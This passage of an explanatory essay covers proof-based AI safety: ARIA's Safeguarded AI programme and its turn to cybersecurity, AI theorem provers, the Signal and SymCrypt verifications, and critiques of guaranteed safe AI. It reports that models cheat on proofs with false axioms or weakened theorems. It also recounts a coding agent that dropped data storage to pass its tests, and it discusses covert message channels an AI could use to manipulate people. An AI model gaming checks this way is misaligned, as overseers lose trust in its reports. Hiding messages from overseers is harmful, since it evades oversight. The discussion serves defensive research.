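Other proofs about transformers cover narrower properties. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives an algorithm that can prove that a particular text makes a model ignore whatever follows it, up to a given length. The researchers tested it on a one-layer model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's attention pattern stays similar when its input changes slightly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) still describes rigorous reasoning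 about general-purpose language models as an open question. It connects transformers to weighted automata, an older mathematical model of language-processing machines for which verification tools already exist.

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might make progress by giving up worst-case proof and estimating how errors typically combine. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has since pursued this idea. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for approximating how activity is distributed in each layer without running the network on any inputs. Paul Christiano, who had worked on FairBot and on probabilistic self-trust a decade earlier, co-wrote the paper. In some experiments the method needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling required for the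 same accuracy, and it did particularly well on rare events, which tests are most likely to miss. So far the results are mainly for untrained networks with random weights, and the theorems limit the average error over such networks, not the error for any particular one.

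## What the Safeguarded AI programme attempted and how its aim changed

Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, is the main practical trial of the idea that AI systems should come with proofs of safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has committed £59 million to it. David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, designed the programme and was its first director. He wanted to show that people could use powerful AI through gatekeepers that allow only what has been proved safe. Since late 2025, ARIA has cancelled or redirected most of the work that would have tested this. The programme now focuses on using AI to produce verified software that can withstand attack.

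### The first plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, described a workflow for turning a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) into a system with a guarantee for one particular task:

1. Experts write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a safety specification, with help from AI models of roughly human ability. People review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.
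2. A training process adapts a frontier model into a controller for the task and favours controllers that are easy to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the risk of harm stays below a set limit under every starting condition the experts allow for.
4. A formally verified program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, a group representing the people affected decides whether the benefits justify deployment.

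One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires the probability of harm to be below 1 in 10,000, and counts harm only to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The verifier therefore has to compare two runs of the world model with the same chance events, one in which the AI acts and one in which it does nothing. Accidents that would have happened anyway don't count against the AI, but a run in which it saved a hundred people and injured one bystander would count as harmful.

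Dalrymple designed each of the programme's three parts to answer an objection:

- **Tooling** would provide a language for models, specifications and proofs, in answer to the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
- **Machine learning** would train a verified controller that outperformed unverified ones in simulation, in answer to the objection that provably safe systems could not compete economically.
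- **Applications** would get an organisation to use such a system in its actual operations, in answer to the objection that everyone would choose mainstream AI anyway.

ARIA named Yoshua Bengio as scientific director and planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single organisation for the machine-learning part. The organisation would need strict security and a board to decide what it could release, because Dalrymple expected its methods to make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse. In its 2025 call for proposals, ARIA envisioned "a secure production facility where frontier AI capabilities remain contained". The facility would produce narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees.

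Dalrymple's most ambitious political hope was that the main players in AI would use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He argued from a simplified game-theoretic model that they might keep to this path, because none of them would gain by leaving it while the others stayed. The argument assumed scientists agreed that the world could get by with this restricted use and that these systems could eventually protect people from uncontrolled AI. The result also depended on how long the path took and how much money it made along the way. Dalrymple aimed for less than 15 years and more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI.

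### What the funded teams produced

ARIA began by paying mathematicians to design a common language for models from different fields. These models have to fit together because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and a new vaccine changes an epidemic. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. Many of the projects use category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures combine. One develops supermartingale certificates, the kind that bounded the risk in the drifting system above, for specifications about the order of events. Vanessa Kosoy also received funding for her learning-theoretic agenda, so the programme paid for both proof-based and learning-based theory. ARIA now lists 15 of the projects as active and seven, including Kosoy's, as closed, without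 giving reasons.

The theorists have begun to publish, and in April 2026 two of the project leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, released a paper on combining Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function proves that a system is stable. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction keeps falling, which shows that the pendulum will come to rest. A system like a power grid is far too large to verify all at once, so it is important to be able to build such a proof from proofs about the parts.

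ARIA set aside £5.4 million for a first phase in which nine applications teams would find out what users needed, collect data and set up benchmarks. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes the plans of two of them. One would use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to analyse AI that automates business processes. The other, SAGEflex, dealt with the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain's grid will have to coordinate. Learning algorithms could let these devices make their own decisions while working together, but grid operators have not adopted them because they lack safety guarantees. The SAGEflex team planned to produce safety specifications, a graded set of test problems and a software platform for comparing solutions.

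ARIA gives a fuller account of a third team, led by the start-up HASH, which worked on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for guaranteed AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA reports no measured savings and no controller running under a guarantee. It also reports no results from clinical trials or mobile networks, which Dalrymple had listed as possible early demonstrations.

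These teams did roughly what the first phase asked, but that phase could not show whether a gatekeeper works better than existing methods. A second phase would have tested this, and Dalrymple had chosen favourable conditions for it. He looked for problems that scientists already understood, that did not depend too sensitively on starting conditions, that came in sizes ranging from trivial to impractical, and that had an existing method for comparison. Success would therefore have been good evidence that a gatekeeper works for grids and supply chains, but much weaker evidence that it would work for an AI doctor or a general-purpose assistant.

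### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning phase

ARIA had funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million award. In November 2025, close to the application deadline, it stopped the selection. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed the same trend. He now expected many of the abilities the award was meant to develop to "come online soon by default". When he told colleagues that he would probably choose no team, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

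His forecast has held up well for one of those abilities, since general-purpose models now write long machine-checked proofs, as they did for DupocBot and its relatives. The case is weaker for training controllers that are easy to verify, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models good at mathematics and programming but much less reason to produce a compact controller for a power grid. Better frontier models also would not supply the secure facility or the board that was to govern releases.

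ARIA then also dropped the second phase of the applications work, but let the existing projects finish. That phase was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explained that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses.) If anyone can use a dangerous model directly, a safer way to use it protects only the people who choose it.

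Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

### The second thesis and the turn to cybersecurity

In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had moved to tooling. She also wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had "become less likely", so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. She starts from a different problem from Dalrymple's, which is that AI agents can produce software much faster than people can check it. She expects the same to happen in science and engineering.

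The enlarged toolkit is for large groups of AI agents working in parallel. Its database would store programs and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, and could refuse a new entry unless it came with a valid proof. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the system would record failed attempts as well as successful ones. Since machines would find and check the proofs, people would spend their time on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the funding therefore goes to research on showing people the hidden assumptions and awkward cases in a specification before they approve it.

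ARIA chose cybersecurity for the first applications because software improves faster than physical infrastructure and because AI has made attacks cheaper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, argues that proof can remove the attacker's usual advantage of needing to find only one way in while the defender has to secure them all. An attack on software works by making code do something its designers did not intend, so if a proof shows that the code always stays within its specification, the attacker has no such behaviour to exploit. Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power stations, waterworks and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated cables.

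This argument covers only attacks that send data to running code. It leaves out attacks that deceive employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or measure a chip's physical emissions. ARIA cites estimates that the covered attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of the damage for other defences to prevent. ARIA also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of expected attacks may miss a real one, and that an assumption in the trusted base may fail in use.

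The programme therefore combines proof with testing. Each "blue team" receives about £2.5–3.5 million and works in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, it builds a component and proves that the component meets a stated specification.
2. For one week, an independent "red team", which has been able to watch all the work, tries to break the component.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and chooses its next target with ARIA.

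The schedule runs from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027, enough time for eight cycles. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.6 million over all eight. That maximum is about half of a typical award, so the programme is relying heavily on AI to find the proofs.

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than the three to six blue teams it had planned for. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has announced these goals but has not reported red-team results for any of the projects' components. More teams can apply, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the next deadline.

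Events have supported the choice of cybersecurity. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later, the British government announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before their release. That increase is about twice Safeguarded AI's entire budget, so the government is still relying mainly on testing.

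### More useful tools, but a smaller aim

ARIA says its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged, and there is a reasonable case for this. A proof checker works equally well whoever finds the proof, so each better model makes the tools more useful at no cost to the programme. The plan in the first thesis also involved building on frontier models, and resilience was among its goals. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on the toolkit, which is open source. Proofs are harder to cheat on than tests, though a model could still exploit a mistake in the specification. The training would give the companies models that reason better, which would in turn make the toolkit more powerful.

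But the programme has largely given up on containing powerful AI by proof. In the first plan, the gatekeeper was meant to restrict the AI system itself. A verified firewall protects one target from any attacker, human or machine, but an AI system can still do harm wherever no verified component blocks it. The project on containing AI agents keeps some of the original aim, and Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

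ARIA stopped the machine-learning work before making the main award, and the applications work before the phase in which an organisation might have used a guaranteed system. The change of course was not based on any failure of gatekeepers. The programme therefore neither refutes nor proves the objections that guaranteed systems could not compete and that nobody would adopt them.

The programme's change of aim is better evidence about timing. In Dalrymple's model, agreement to wait depended on guaranteed systems earning a large enough share of what unconstrained AI could earn. Frontier models became more valuable while work on the guaranteed alternatives had only reached interviews and benchmarks, which made it harder to persuade anyone to wait.

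The new plan also relies more on AI systems that nobody has proved safe. Ammann wants to use them without trusting them blindly, but she admits that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She asks whether the programme should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". If a model is not steerable, the checker will still catch any invalid proof it produces, but it will not catch something the model leaves out when helping to write the specification.

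## The case that AI systems make proof affordable

ARIA's new plan relies on AI systems to write most of the proofs. When people had to write them, formal verification cost too much for all but a few critical programs, and engineers who agreed that a proof was better than a test usually settled for the test. Supporters of proof argue that language models have removed most of this cost. A model can write a long proof in hours, and a proof assistant's kernel can check it, so nobody has to trust the model. Checking proofs was always easy, and if finding them becomes easy too, the main practical objection to proof as an outside check becomes much weaker.

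### What a proof used to cost

The standard example of how much work proof used to take is seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. It had about 8,700 lines of C when Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced their proof in 2009. They wrote about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle to show that the C code meets its specification, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. They estimated the whole effort at about 20 person-years. About 11 of those went into the proof of seL4 itself, and the rest went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years.

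At a round $100,000 per person-year, the 11 person-years come to more than $120 per line of C. Few companies would pay that for a program they expect to change next month. Changes also added to the cost, because altering the code usually breaks part of the proof, which somebody has to repair.

### How a language model finds a proof

A language-model prover works by trial and error, and Lean or another proof assistant judges each attempt. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

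1. The prover receives the statement in Lean's language: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
2. The model proposes writing a as 2k and b as 2m. Lean carries out this step and returns what is left to prove, which is that 2k + 2m is twice some whole number.
3. The model proposes k × m as that number. Lean rejects the step and returns the equation that failed.
4. The model proposes k + m. Lean accepts this, and the kernel checks the finished proof.

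Some provers write a whole proof at once and use Lean's error messages to repair it. Developers can also use Lean's results to train the model through reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to accepted proofs, and no human has to grade the attempts.

This training needs a huge supply of problems, but mathematicians have written only a small part of their subject in Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof got around the shortage by translating problems automatically. It turned 80 million statements into formal ones and learned to prove them by reinforcement learning, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能* ("Artificial Intelligence"), a press summary of the system's 2025 paper in *Nature*. A mistranslated problem does little harm during training, since a proof of it is still a correct proof of something, but it does much more harm later, when somebody wants to rely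 on the result.

Training gives the model good guesses about what to try next, much as experience does for a mathematician. The number of possible proofs still grows exponentially, and the guesses may be poor on problems unlike those in its training data.

### Provers in mathematics

AlphaProof first attracted wide attention in July 2024, when it and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) equated this result with a silver medal. The problems were written for gifted school pupils, and their setters already knew the answers.

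Its successors work on unsolved problems. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes AlphaProof Nexus, which has settled long-standing open problems without human help and supplied a machine-checked proof for each. Provers that anyone can download have also become strong. By 2025, the open model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could prove nearly nine in ten of the problems in miniF2F, a standard set taken mostly from school competitions.

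Some AI systems write ordinary mathematical prose instead, and human experts have to check it. The two approaches now overlap. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. When there is a Lean proof, Lean's kernel checks the argument, and the reader can concentrate on whether the formal theorem means what the manuscript claims. Without one, a qualified reader has to check every step, and with so many manuscripts the shortage of such readers becomes a serious problem.

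Success in mathematics is only partial evidence that AI systems can prove theorems about software. The hard part of proving a famous conjecture is finding an idea, since the conjecture may fit on one line and specialists agree about what it means. A theorem about a program may need thousands of lines just to state, and its proof tends to be tedious rather than deep and has to change whenever the program does. Agents could take over this work even without mathematical originality, provided they can keep thousands of small steps consistent.

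### Cryptographic code at a few dollars a line

The success rates that Tegmark reported in 2025 came from a test of "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Models did much better in Dafny than in Lean, partly because Dafny passes many proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model must supply more of the proof.

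Those were short exercises, and agents have since worked on software that people use. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, along with new code that Microsoft does not yet distribute. They wanted to verify code as programmers had written it, in the language Rust, instead of asking programmers to adopt a special language. The method has four steps:

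1. Experts, sometimes with AI help, copy the published cryptographic standard into Lean, if possible line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two texts side by side.
2. Two conventional programs, Charon and Aeneas, translate the Rust code into Lean definitions.
3. AI agents prove that the translated code does what the standard requires and never stops with a runtime error.
4. Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

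One small function, for example, takes a number x and should return the remainder when x is divided by 3,329. It uses multiplication and subtraction instead of division. The theorem states that if x is less than 6,658, the function finishes without an error and returns the right remainder. The proof has to show that a multiplication does not overflow the computer's 64-bit numbers, that a subtraction does not go below zero, and that the answer is correct. Lean's automatic tools prove all three.

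The project covers about 16,700 lines of Rust and has 237,000 lines of Lean. Agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for some 5,100 theorems. Early on, the team took about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, implement and verify another entire algorithm, and people then spent a few days reviewing the result.

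Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying code from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust, compared with over $120 per line in the rough calculation for seL4. The comparison favors the agents, because the newer estimate presumably leaves out the salaries of the experts who built the tools and reviewed the specifications. Rust also restricts which part of a program may change a piece of data, which removes much of the reasoning about memory that C requires. Ho and colleagues do not estimate how much of the saving is due to AI, because their tools and the models improved at the same time. But even if the true cost were ten times their estimate, it would still be well below seL4's.

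The models are also improving quickly. Ho and colleagues chose seven proofs that they thought would each take a person hours and hundreds of lines. Of three recent models, only Claude Opus 5 completed all seven, each in a single session, and it was about 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times cheaper than the earlier Opus 4.8. Seven proofs from one project are a small sample, but they are more like real verification work than the 2025 exercises.

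Attempting the proofs also exposed bugs. One was in code for FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM. A function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It combines all the differences into one number, subtracts 1 and shifts the result right by eight binary places. If the lists differ in every binary place, the combined difference is 65,535. Subtracting 1 gives 65,534, and shifting by eight places gives 255, so the function treats two completely different lists as equal. Shifting by 16 places gives the correct result, 0. The mistake could have made the program return a value that depended on a secret when it should have rejected a message. After the fix, Lean's tools proved the function correct automatically.

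Two other defects were also found by other means. SymCrypt's own engineers found a bug in the hash function SHAKE by comparing the outputs of different implementations, and outside auditors found a wrong bound in a runtime check. Good testing therefore finds some of the same bugs as the proof in code that many experts examine, but only the proof shows that no others of the kinds it covers remain.

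Agents can also move existing proofs to new tools. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates, originally took six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents working in parallel ported it to Lean in six weeks. They had a finished proof to follow, so this is better evidence of how much work it takes to maintain and reuse proofs than of how much it takes to write the first one.

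### The Signal proofs

In November 2026, DeepMind announced the most ambitious project so far. Its system, AlphaProof Code, proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that underlies message encryption in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The work took four weeks. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes proofs that reach down to individual machine instructions.

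Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, give the technical details. The proofs cover the handshake in which two people first agree on a secret, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. They establish four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy.** An eavesdropper cannot learn the secret that the two people agree on.
- **Authentication.** Each person is talking to the person they think they are.
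- **Forward secrecy.** Someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security.** A conversation becomes private again after an attacker loses access to a device.

Researchers and AI models began the project by translating Signal's security goals into specifications in Lean, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents also wrote definitions of what each Arm processor instruction does. Other agents then searched for proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. Tom's Hardware reports that of the resulting 6.5 million lines of Lean, about 1.2 million cover the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million cover whether the machine code implements the protocol.

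Working on machine code removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct, which is a large assumption. Ho and colleagues have to trust the Rust compiler and the two programs that translate Rust into Lean. Chaudhuri and colleagues examine the compiler's output, so a compiler bug that violated one of the properties would make the proof fail. They have to trust their description of the processor instead.

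The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. This could mean that the code is sound or that the specifications are too weak to reveal its flaws, so they also put two real bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, back into an isolated copy and tested the system on it. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system produced a machine-checked proof in both cases that the altered version was insecure. That is stronger evidence than a failure to prove it secure, which might only mean that the agents gave up too early. But two known bugs are too few to show how often the specifications would miss an unknown one.

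Earlier work also contributed to the speed. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the researchers acknowledged a head start, because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. The verification firm Cryspen did some of that work. Its *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that the proofs run automatically whenever Signal's engineers change the code, and raise an error if a change breaks an expected property. Cryspen's proofs covered only the core of one new component, so DeepMind's agents still went much further.

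Google would not disclose what the four-week project cost, and running many agents for that long could be expensive. Chaudhuri himself told *Wired* that there was a long way to go before anyone could do the same for all the world's software.

The result covers one library, compiled for one kind of processor running Linux. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic operations satisfy contracts stating how each should behave. Ho and colleagues verify this layer in SymCrypt, so in principle other teams could fill the gap with similar proofs. The result does not cover the rest of the Signal app, so malicious code added there to copy messages from the screen would not violate any of the theorems.

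### Gaps, false axioms and kernel bugs

A proof that Lean accepts can still be worthless. Ho and colleagues found that models try to "cheat" by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal. With the function that computes remainders, a model could easily weaken the theorem to cover only numbers below 3,329. Each of these numbers is its own remainder, so a function that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The model could just as easily add an axiom that every input is below 3,329. That axiom contradicts arithmetic, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including that the function works.

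Developers can block the crudest versions of this. *Maestro* (2026), a system of cooperating proof agents, gives the agent that writes the code a file in which it may edit only certain marked parts. It must not change the specification or the theorem. Its instructions also forbid several features of Lean:

- **sorry** fills a gap in a proof, so that Lean can process the rest of the file.
- **implemented_by** makes the compiled program use different code from the code in the proof.
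- **native_decide** settles a question by running a compiled program and accepting its answer, so the compiler joins the trusted base.

A model can fail to follow its instructions, so a separate program should enforce these rules. The program can do this simply by comparing the final theorem with the approved one and having Lean list every axiom the proof uses.

A complete ban on extra axioms would be too strict, however. Ho and colleagues describe processors' special instructions for fast arithmetic in about 400 lines of axioms copied from the manufacturers' manuals. They also allow native_decide. Someone therefore has to decide which additions are acceptable, and an error in one of those 400 lines could make a false theorem provable.

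The kernel could also have a bug. A human mathematician is unlikely to stumble on an invalid proof that the kernel accepts. The risk is more serious with a model that has learned from millions of verdicts, because training rewards whatever the kernel accepts. The best safeguard is for independent programmers to write other kernels for the same language and run the finished proof through all of them. An invalid proof would then have to exploit a bug in every kernel. This adds little work, because it repeats only the checking.

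### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

No proof kernel can detect that a specification omits a requirement. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store the data, and the result passed all its tests. A formal specification that did not mention storage would also have allowed the change, with a valid proof.

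Lorica's own example of successful verification has a similar problem. The project lean-zip proves that if you compress a file and then decompress it, you get the original back. Compression software must have this property, but a program that returned every file unchanged would have it too, so the theorem must be paired with another about the compressed file.

Models have not been reliable at writing specifications. On Verina, a 2025 benchmark of small programming tasks in Lean, only about half of the best model's specifications permitted all correct behaviour and nothing else. Current models are much stronger, so that rate is probably out of date, but it suggests that the problem is not confined to rare or contrived cases.

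In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a recent case in which a model wrote almost everything. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software package in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not establish that the code is correct, because the proofs concern only the model's own description of the code and its own idea of what the code should do. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the need for experts, but their argument is sound. DeepMind's researchers, who put most of their effort into specifications, reached much the same view. Tom's Hardware quotes them as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

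Researchers have several ways to test a specification before they rely on it. Ho and colleagues can run theirs as programs, so they compare the outputs with official test results. They also prove facts that should follow from a correct specification, for example that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original. Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiment with old bugs is also a test of the specification, which would be too weak if it still held for the altered code. None of these checks can show that a specification is complete, but a serious omission would go unnoticed only if all of them missed it.

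People also have far less to read than the size of the proofs suggests. A commenter on Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, asked who was going to read six million lines of Lean. People need to understand only the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions on which the proofs rest. That is a dense book of about 900 pages, by the commenter's measure of 10,000 lines to a 350-page paperback. For SymCrypt, the central part of the specification has only about 2,800 lines.

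Cryptography is a favourable case because committees have spent years writing down exactly what the algorithms should do. The standards behind the SymCrypt project run to over 25,000 lines of text that reviewers can compare with the Lean version. Most software has no such document, so its developers would have to work out the requirements themselves, and making proofs easier to produce does little to help with that.

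Chaudhuri opposes saving the remaining labour by having AI write the specification as well and people approve it without much scrutiny. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, he compared a world in which AI generates both the goals and the proofs to one in which it sits exams that it has set for itself. He would let models draft the specifications but have experts review each one, along with the parts of the proof that the agents flag. In the Signal project, the agents flagged 1 per cent of the codebase. If that means the Lean code, experts would still have about 65,000 lines to review. They also depend on the agents to flag the right lines.

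## Whether a proof about a model protects anyone in the world

A proof protects people only if the system it describes behaves like the one they use. For the Signal code, real processors must behave as the researchers described them. For a car or a biological laboratory, a mathematical model must correctly describe the physics and what people do. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that no model will be good enough in the near future to guarantee safety against the most serious AI threats. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, criticised similar proposals in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal before taking over Safeguarded AI, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

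The critics make four separate claims: that nobody can model the world well enough, that nobody can define harm, that the safeguard would be as hard to build as the AI, and that it would be too restrictive for anyone to adopt.

### Modelling the world

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that errors in its onboard software would not make the rover fail. Their proofs did not cover the landing, or even rule out a faulty transistor stopping the computer.

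Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Simulating the body would also require a detailed description of its starting state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 million gigabytes.

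Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. A sound over-approximation includes everything that can happen, and perhaps some things that cannot. For example, an engineer may need to know only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. To rule out an infectious virus, Ammann would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of the viral proteins could help the virus enter a cell, it could not infect anyone. This requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but in principle it would never pass a virus that infects humans.

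This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it covers only one kind of harm, so a virus that destroys crops would pass. Somebody would also have to show that the predictions about proteins never err in the dangerous direction, and Ammann admits that the whole scheme is beyond current abilities. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro suggests a simpler scheme in which a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and a synthesis machine would provably make only those. The proof would then cover only the machine, and people would rely on the board's judgement about biology.

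Caution also makes a model less useful. A car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop in 25 metres if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second each second. On ice, where the brakes might slow it by only 2, it needs 100 metres. A gatekeeper that always allows for ice will keep the car 100 metres from any obstacle, even on a dry road. One that assumes a dry road will allow normal driving but fail on ice. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find a model that is both sound and informative enough to be useful, and in another comment he calls the claim "risible".

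Supporters hope to avoid much of this difficulty with monitors and backup controllers. In the "black-box simplex" design that Ammann describes, the verifier checks before each step that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards, so it does not have to prove that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. If it cannot confirm this, the backup takes over immediately. A neural network could therefore drive a car in any way that always left the backup room to stop. This largely answers Dickson's objection that guarantees would hold only for short periods, since the verifier can renew a short guarantee at every step. But calculating how much room the backup needs still requires a model of the brakes and the road.

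Monitoring would still be useful if developers had a guarantee, because it checks the guarantee's assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but concludes too quickly that a real guarantee would make it pointless. His objection is fairer as a criticism of the word "guaranteed", which suggests that no conditions remain. Another commenter described the approach as one layer of "swiss cheese", meaning one of several imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses, and concluded that its name was misleading.

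Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. This is a reasonable reading of Tegmark and Omohundro, who want to make harm physically impossible. But Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a bound on the probability of harm.

### Specifying harm

A verifier could not determine which outcomes are harmful even from a perfect model. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and developers cannot know where a chatbot's answers will end up. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, objects that a proof of safety in an open world would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance.

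Ammann largely concedes the point about chatbots, because language is too open a domain. For other systems, she argues, engineers can list the conditions a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, rather than define harm in general. They can specify the system's useful work separately. AI tools could search for cases missing from the list, although models have often written inadequate specifications. The system may still cause harms that nobody thought to list.

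Manipulation is especially difficult to rule out, because an AI system behind a gatekeeper could still influence the people who read its answers. It could hide a message in its choice between two equally correct solutions. Ammann therefore suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit per question. Over 1,000 questions, this could still add up to 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. One commenter proposed limiting the number of questions, and pointed out that the time or energy spent on an answer could also carry a message.

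However, few useful tasks have only one correct solution. If a million different programs would meet a specification, the choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information. Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits instead of a proof that only one solution exists. That would make the method more practical, but nobody knows how many bits a highly capable system would need to manipulate someone.

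### Whether the safeguard is as hard to build as the AI

Hatfield-Dodds argues that the guaranteed safe AI proposal moves the problem without solving it, because developers still have to convince people that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also says that model weights are far too complicated to verify. Ammann mostly agrees about the weights, but the proposal does not require anyone to verify them.

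Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but not soon enough with models and specifications. He argues that experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, so adding AI systems of human ability might not change much. He concludes that supporters would need superintelligence, which would arrive too late to be useful.

Events have supported the first half of his forecast. In early 2025 Ammann noted that the share of miniF2F problems solved had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, and AI agents have since proved properties of software that millions of people use. His conclusion about superintelligence looks too strong, because these agents made proofs easier to produce without it. There is much less evidence about world models. Ammann points to WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a program that describes its environment, and hopes for assistants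 that draft models for people to review. A readable draft could still omit a rare interaction that no reviewer knows about.

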